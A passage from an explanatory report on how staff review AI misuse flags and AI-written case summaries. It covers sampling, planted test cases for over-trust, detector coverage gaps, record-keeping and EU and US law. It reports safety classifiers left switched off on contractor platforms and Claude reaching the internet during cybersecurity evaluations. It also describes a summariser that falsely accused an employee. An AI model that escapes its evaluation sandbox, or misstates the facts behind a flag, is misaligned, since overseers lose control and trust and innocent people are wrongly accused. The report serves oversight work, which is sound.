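1 − C(*N* − *h*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In this case, it works out at

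1 − (190 × 189 × 188 × 187) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 19%.

So the reviewer will miss all four about four times out of five. A larger sample helps, but the time rises quickly.

| Exchanges opened | Reading time | Chance of finding at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 19% |
| 32 | 1.6 hours | 50% |
| 87 | 4.4 hours | 90% |

Reading ten exchanges works much better for testing a claimed pattern. If, according to the summary, about 150 of the 200 exchanges involve clicking on adverts, a random ten should include seven or eight of them. If the true number were only 20, the chance of finding five or more would be about one in a thousand. A reviewer who finds seven can be confident that the pattern in the summary isn't made up.

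Sampling is just as weak at finding isolated facts in the user's favour. In the pension case, the two decisive exchanges out of 60 were the manager's note and the employee's request for help reporting the blocked upload. A random sample of ten would include at least one of them only 31% of the time. A targeted search is more promising for both purposes. Software can pull out every exchange with an upload, a blocked action or a mention of permission, and the reviewer can read those in addition to the random sample.

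### A second reviewer

A second opinion is most valuable when a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as when a firm is about to dismiss someone or a developer is about to call the police. Decisions to clear a user suspected of planning violence are also hard to reverse, because nobody appeals against them. A case is disputed if the reviewer and the policy-reading model still disagree after the checks.

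The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision, because a colleague's verdict could sway them as an AI's can. Combining separate judgements helps. In Jain and colleagues' full set of 1,918 sentences, individual raters working without AI were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If five raters made their mistakes independently and every sentence were equally hard, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, probably because some sentences misled most of the raters.

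The same limit applies to a compliance team. The reviewers in the earlier queue correctly confirmed about 428 real breaches and wrongly confirmed about 250 false alarms. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks all 678. If their mistakes were independent, both reviewers would wrongly confirm only about 12 of the false alarms. They would disagree about the other 238 and about 21 real breaches, so a senior colleague would have 259 disputes to settle. In practice, the two would share more of their mistakes, especially if they had the same training and read the same misleading quotations. A second reviewer who starts from the record instead of the selected quotations is less likely to repeat an error the selection caused.

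### Measuring over-trust with planted cases

A team can follow every step and still not know whether its reviewers trust the AI too much. It can check by adding planted cases, whose correct answers it already knows, to the ordinary queue. These can come from old investigations that settled the facts or from exchanges staff have staged. Some should include correct AI advice and others wrong advice, such as the reversed verdicts with borrowed justifications that Bono gave security analysts. It seems fairest to tell reviewers that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones. The software must remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

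In each planted case, the reviewer records a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores for this kind of data in 2023, which Jain and colleagues consider a richer way to assess over-reliance and under-reliance:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

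relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would ideally both be 1. Suppose a team's reviewers make 40 wrong first judgements on cases where the AI's advice is right, and correct 30 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 30 / 40 = 0.75. On cases where the advice is wrong, they make 20 right first judgements, keep 8 and abandon 12, so their relative self-reliance is 8 / 20 = 0.40.

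Overall accuracy would hide this problem. The advice corrected 30 wrong decisions and made 12 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 18 correct decisions. But a live queue has a different mix of cases. Suppose 1,000 flags include 80 real breaches, the AI advises "breach" every time, and 80% of first judgements are right. Reviewers would at first miss 16 of the 80 breaches, and the advice would correct 12 of those misses. They would also correctly clear 736 of the 920 false alarms, but the advice would then lead them to confirm about 442 of those as breaches. Real reviewers would presumably learn to distrust advice that was wrong so often, but the example shows why the two scores need to stay separate.

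Small samples make both scores imprecise. With a score of 8 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so pooling the results makes more sense than ranking individual reviewers. If 80% of first judgements are right, a team needs about 25 planted cases with wrong advice to get 20 usable ones, and about 200 with right advice to get 40. These 225 cases would add about 4% to the queue of 5,448. The team should repeat the test from time to time, because Jain and colleagues' raters responded differently to the same assistance after more practice.

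### Warning signs in the review logs

Ordinary logs can show signs of over-trust sooner and with less effort than planted cases. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation, so none is enough to accuse a reviewer of carelessness.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total agreement with the AI | Reviewers copy its verdict | The cases are easy and the AI is usually right | See whether the reviewers catch planted errors |
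| Very short review times | Nobody reads the record | The messages are short, or many are duplicates or staged tests | Compare the time with the amount of text |
| Citations never opened | Reviewers rely on the summary | The summary quotes the whole passage, or the reviewer opened the history another way | Check the access logs for the full record |

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is easier to interpret if the team already has an estimate of the AI's precision. A reviewer who confirms 98% of the flags in a queue where only 8% are right must be making many mistakes, but confirming 98% is unremarkable if 97% are right. Review times are easiest to interpret when they are extreme. For example, nobody can read five cited exchanges of 750 words each in 40 seconds.

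Logs become less informative if managers set targets for them. Reviewers who know that the software counts opened citations can click on every one without reading any. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

### Cases that the software never flagged

However carefully reviewers check flagged cases, they learn nothing about the breaches that the software missed. Some of those breaches scored below the threshold, and the detector never ran on others.

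Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a large gap of the second kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, figures that also appear in thezvi's commentary on the report. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic, so no flags reached a reviewer.

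After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same breakdown of these transcripts as The Next Web.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
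| Deliberate red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers as a test) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations with potential dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But thezvi points out that someone building a weapon may be stuck on one problem that a single exchange could solve.

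The audit is good evidence about the 62 conversations, because people read every one, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming group. According to The Next Web, the report acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A red-teaming label is therefore a poor reason to clear a transcript. If staff checked 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no real misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse at the 95% confidence level.

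Conclusions about the remaining traffic depend on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed. Neither outlet reports that number, or any human check of the transcripts the model cleared. A random check would have been of limited use. If staff read 3,000 cleared exchanges and found nothing, the rate of misuse could still be 0.1%, or about 133,000 exchanges. The red-teaming transcripts offer a better test, because the company knows the testers were trying to get dangerous answers. If the model flagged 378 of 420 such attempts involving biology, its recall on them was 90%. If it flagged 378 of 3,780, its recall was 10%. Real misuse may be less obvious than a tester's attempts, so even a high figure would be an optimistic estimate of the model's recall on real misuse.

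An audit can also fail before any model reads a transcript. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity evaluations after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later said that its AI-run search had missed other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

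Both failures concerned coverage, which is easier to check than accuracy. A developer can count the exchanges each product handled in a day and compare the total with the number the detector scored. On the feedback platforms, the difference would have averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. Staff can also send a known harmful test message through every product each day and confirm that it reaches the review queue. This would catch cases where the detector runs but its flags don't reach reviewers. Anthropic concluded that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web, so a single repair is not enough.

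Breaches that the detector checked but missed are hard to find by random sampling. The earlier system missed 50 breaches among 994,552 unflagged interactions, so a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one. A team can find more by sampling interactions that scored just below the threshold, or by running a second detector that works differently.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second detector. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It gives the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially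 harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Those figures measure agreement with another model. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million interactions, so a team would have to rely on the priority scores to choose what to read. A user who has tricked Claude into helping might also have convinced it that the conversation is harmless. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

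Using two detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both miss. If the first finds *a* confirmed breaches, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*. If *a* is 100, *b* is 80 and *m* is 60, the total is about 133. The detectors have found 120 different breaches between them, so about 13 remain. The formula assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. Two language models probably overlook many of the same things, in which case the true number of missed breaches is higher.

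## Recording the decision and the law that governs it

Months after a reviewer closes a case, the user may appeal or a regulator may ask how the firm reached its decision. The file should contain more than a verdict and a summary, so that whoever picks it up can decide the case again without asking the first reviewer what happened.

### What a case record needs

The file must contain the interaction history or a secure pointer to it. A pointer avoids a second copy of sensitive material, but it becomes useless if a routine deletion removes the original. The firm therefore has to exempt cases from routine deletion while they are open or can still be appealed. The file should also include a hash, a short code calculated from the history. If anyone alters the history, a newly calculated hash will not match the one on file.

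The file should contain the summary and rationale exactly as the reviewer saw them. If the software writes a new summary each time someone opens a case, the person hearing an appeal will read a different text from the one that influenced the decision. Rerunning the model may not reproduce the old text, since models can give conflicting verdicts even on identical input. The file should also state the threshold and the versions of the classifier, summariser and their prompts in use at the time.

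The policy can change too. If a firm tightened its rule on client data on 1 June, a reviewer who opens a May case in July needs the wording that applied in May.

A log of what reviewers opened, and in what order, shows whether they read the record and whether they formed a view before seeing the AI's. The firm should tell reviewers about this log, because keeping it means monitoring them too.

The file also needs the decision and the reviewer's own reasons. It is better for the reasons box to start empty, because if the software fills it in with the AI's rationale and the reviewer only has to click "accept", nobody can later tell whether the reviewer agreed or just didn't object. The reasons should state which facts decided the case and how the reviewer dealt with the strongest evidence against the decision.

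### The finished note in the client-records case

In the invented pension-company case, the corrected summary left three questions open: whether the 40 pasted rows were real, why the employee selected the live client file, and whether she reported the blocked upload. Suppose the reviewer has now followed them up. The finished note might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | 2.1, version of 1 March: staff must not put clients' personal data into the AI assistant |
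| Original record | 60 exchanges from 12 May, in the restricted archive, with a hash from the day of the flag |
| Cause of the flag | Client-data classifier 3.2 scored exchange 7 at 0.94 (threshold 0.80) |
| First judgement | "Can't tell yet. Are the 40 rows real clients?" Recorded before the summary was visible |
| Summary as shown | Exact text, model version and prompt attached. Six of its seven claims are wrong or unsupported, and it omits exchanges 3 and 58. Corrected version also attached |
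| What the reviewer read | All 60 exchanges, the training file, the upload log and the compliance team's inbox |
| Findings | All 40 rows match the training file. The manager confirms writing the note. The firm's software blocked the live file before any data left. Compliance received the employee's report 25 minutes later |
| Decision | Pasting the rows: no breach. Trying to attach the live file: accidental, no data disclosed. Reminder about file names, no disciplinary action |
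| Reviewer's reasons | "She knew the rule, because she refused the same upload in exchange 23. That could make the later attempt look worse. I think it was a mistake because she asked at once whether anything had gone out, and then reported it" |
| Still unknown | Why she selected the live file |
| What would change the decision | An earlier attempt to upload it, or evidence that she knew which file she had chosen |

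The note contains two decisions because the flag covered only the pasted rows, while the more serious conduct came later. It also keeps the flawed summary beside the corrected one. The flawed version shows why the case looked like data theft, and to find out what went wrong, the people who maintain the summariser need to see it.

A second reviewer who gives more weight to exchange 23 could reasonably choose a formal warning instead, and could do so from this file without interviewing everyone again.

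### Why a stored summary can't replace the original

If the firm in this case had deleted the long history and kept only the summary, it would have had a document stating that the employee uploaded live client data and emailed the output to herself, and nothing to disprove it. Firms may want to keep only summaries because they take up less space and seem more private.

Even an accurate summary is selective, because whoever wrote it had a particular rule in mind. If the firm later investigated how the manager handled client files, it might need details from exchange 3 that were irrelevant to the employee's case.

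Deleting the original doesn't remove the privacy problem either, because a summary can be more sensitive than the history. It gathers the most damaging parts of 60 exchanges into a few sentences and may add a false accusation. This is a good reason to give summaries the same access controls as the conversations, a rule Sumers and colleagues describe. It also makes sense to delete the two together. EU data protection law lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, so a firm could keep dismissed cases until the time for appeals and audits has passed, and confirmed ones for longer.

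Few people should be able to open the material while it exists. In Purview, an administrator has to opt investigators in, investigators see only the policies they have permission to view, and the software keeps audit logs. Microsoft receives no customer data from these investigations unless an investigator agrees to share it when reporting a message as misclassified, so investigators should check what a message contains before reporting it.

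### Whom the rules bind

Different laws apply to a firm that supervises its staff and to an AI developer that closes a customer's account. The table covers the main EU rules and the one for US brokers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The design of tools that monitor staff |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Deployers, the organisations that use those systems | Employers' oversight, logs and explanations |
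| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | Discipline or account bans without a real human decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services | Removed content and closed accounts |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms that belong to FINRA | Supervision of staff and their communications |

### The EU AI Act and the monitoring of workers

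The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One category in its Annex III covers AI intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. This category doesn't cover spam filters, but it probably covers a tool sold to detect misconduct by staff and help decide what happens to them. The annex has no category for an AI developer's checks on its customers.

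Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A supplier could argue that its summariser only prepares material for a person. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability. Producing a usage summary that assesses one employee's conduct is very likely profiling, but a tool that only translates messages might be exempt.

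Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The experiments on reviewers suggest that an on-screen warning would do little to prevent over-reliance, so a provider that uses one to meet this last requirement seems to have a weak basis for claiming that oversight is effective.

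Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior reviewer who can't reverse a flag without a manager's approval arguably lacks the necessary authority. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

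Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A dismissed employee could therefore ask what the software contributed, and the firm would struggle to answer if it hadn't kept the summary the reviewer saw.

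The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A firm that buys a monitoring tool now will probably still be using it then, so it has good reason to ask for these features in the contract.

### When a flag counts as the decision

The GDPR already applies, and it covers customers as well as staff. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

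Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the bank would owe an explanation that only the agency could give, and the agency would have no duty to give it.

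The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it applies only by analogy to a flag that stays inside a firm. The analogy is worrying for a team whose reviewers uphold 98% of flags after 40 seconds each, because their review looks like a formality. The reviewers in the earlier queue are in a better position because they upheld only 678 of 5,448 flags, which is good evidence that the flag didn't decide the outcome. Case notes with the reviewers' own reasons would help to prove this.

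The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. This is much like showing a contrast case. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

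The word "actually" matters when a separate language model writes the rationale. Suppose the investment bank had automatically suspended the analyst who asked for a shorter email to send to her brother. Telling her that she was planning to share deal information with a relative would be plausible, but it would misstate why the classifier flagged her request, since it had reacted to the word "confidential" in a footer. So the law can require a faithful explanation when a decision is fully automated.

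### Closed accounts and the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove content or close an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must be as precise as reasonably possible.

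A hosting service stores information at a user's request. A social network clearly does this, but it's less clear which features of an AI assistant do, if any. A stored file or shared conversation fits the definition fairly well, but a single request sent through a developer's API (which lets other software use the model) fits it poorly. The duty to give a statement of reasons also doesn't cover high-volume deceptive commercial content, so some spammers wouldn't receive one.

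Unless they are small, online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also let users complain for at least six months after a decision. Article 20 forbids these platforms from deciding the complaints by automated means alone.

### Brokers in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its Rule 3110 requires each member firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The system must include review of correspondence and internal communications about the firm's securities business. Records of these reviews must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action taken on significant regulatory issues. Under the rule's supplementary material, merely opening a communication isn't sufficient review.

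That standard is stricter than Purview's requirement to view a message before acting on it, but the required record is much less detailed than the note in the client-records case. The rule doesn't require a record of the reviewer's reasons on every message, or of any AI summary the reviewer saw. But it makes replacing originals with summaries hard, because brokers must keep the communications themselves, generally for at least three years under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. It is less clear whether a prompt to an in-house AI assistant counts as a communication.

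FINRA's June 2024 Regulatory Notice 24-09 reminds members that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. If a firm uses such tools to review correspondence, its procedures should cover data privacy and the model's accuracy and reliability. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. The report isn't binding, but a broker that followed it would already have much of the case record.

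### Reasons for the reviewer and reasons for the affected person

A reviewer needs the score, the threshold, the facts on both sides and a list of the information the system couldn't access. The person affected needs to know what the firm believes they did, which rule it applied, what part the software played and how to object. Passing on some of the reviewer's material could cause harm, since a colleague's name could expose whoever reported the conduct and an exact threshold could help someone avoid the next flag.

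After the client-records case, the firm might write to the employee:

> Our software flagged your conversation with the AI assistant on 12 May as a possible disclosure of client records. A reviewer read all 60 exchanges. The 40 rows you pasted came from the training file, so pasting them did not break the rule. You also tried to attach the live client file, but our systems blocked it. We accept that this was probably a mistake, and you reported it promptly. We are reminding you to check file names and are taking no other action. If you disagree, you can ask for a different reviewer.

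Sending her the AI's original rationale would have been much worse, because it contained a false accusation. The firm also shouldn't give her a more comfortable reason than the real one. For example, if the reviewer had relied on exchange 23, the letter would have to mention it so that she could respond.

She may eventually read the internal note too. The GDPR gives people a right of access to their personal data, and in *Nowak* (2017) the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's comments on an employee are very probably the employee's personal data, although a firm can sometimes withhold parts to protect other people. Reviewers should write every note assuming its subject will see it.

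### Reviewing a case without the content

A case record is complete only if someone keeps the conversation, and many business customers don't want the AI developer to keep it. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. Its older checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, so they have the same weakness that let the click farm through.

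In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also still developing an option to keep them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take action against the customer. The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review. The scheme excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, which cites Axios.

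Anthropic began with the opposite approach, announcing in June 2026 that it would retain prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days and then delete them, with rare exceptions for flagged material. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The policy keeps human review possible, but customers complained about it.

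In November the company released an early version of an alternative. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers can now keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. The customer receives an alert with details of the transcript. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an industry group describes how eight of its members helped define what a large bank would need, including the conditions under which a person may look at the data.

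Under both schemes, a reviewer at the AI developer can count alerts, compare their severity and see whether a customer's alerts are increasing. Without the customer's help, the reviewer can't check whether an alert describes the conversation correctly or whether the work was authorised. Suppose 1,000 accounts each produce one alert marked "cyber misuse, high", and 300 belong to attackers while 700 belong to security teams testing their own systems. The alerts look the same to the developer, so suspending every account would wrong 700 customers, and suspending none would leave 300 attackers active.

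Appeals can supply the missing information, because customers may choose to share relevant content with OpenAI. A security team could send its written authorisation and the flagged exchanges, but a law firm might be unable to do the same without breaching a client's confidence. Customers also decide what to send, and an attacker has little reason to share the exchanges that prove the attack. A hash could prove that a customer hadn't altered an exchange, but not that they had included every relevant one.

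The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including how it would handle false positives. The company promised a technical white paper for September. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in late November that the rollout had begun in September, but neither its article nor Metz's mentions a white paper, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one. The most useful details it could include are the false-alarm rate, the exact fields in the signal, and whether OpenAI ever suspends a customer on the signal alone. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems.

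OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. iXBT explains that the computation runs in isolated hardware, with access controls that outsiders can verify. That could give customers good evidence about who can read their data, but not about whether an alert is right.

The customer's own reviewers can judge that much better because they have the full alert and the conversation. They may also be less willing to find a breach, especially if the suspect is a senior colleague or the firm approved the activity. If they find one, they should base the decision on the conversation. If an employer in the EU dismisses someone because of an AI developer's alert, without reading its own copy of the transcript, the facts are close to those in the SCHUFA case.
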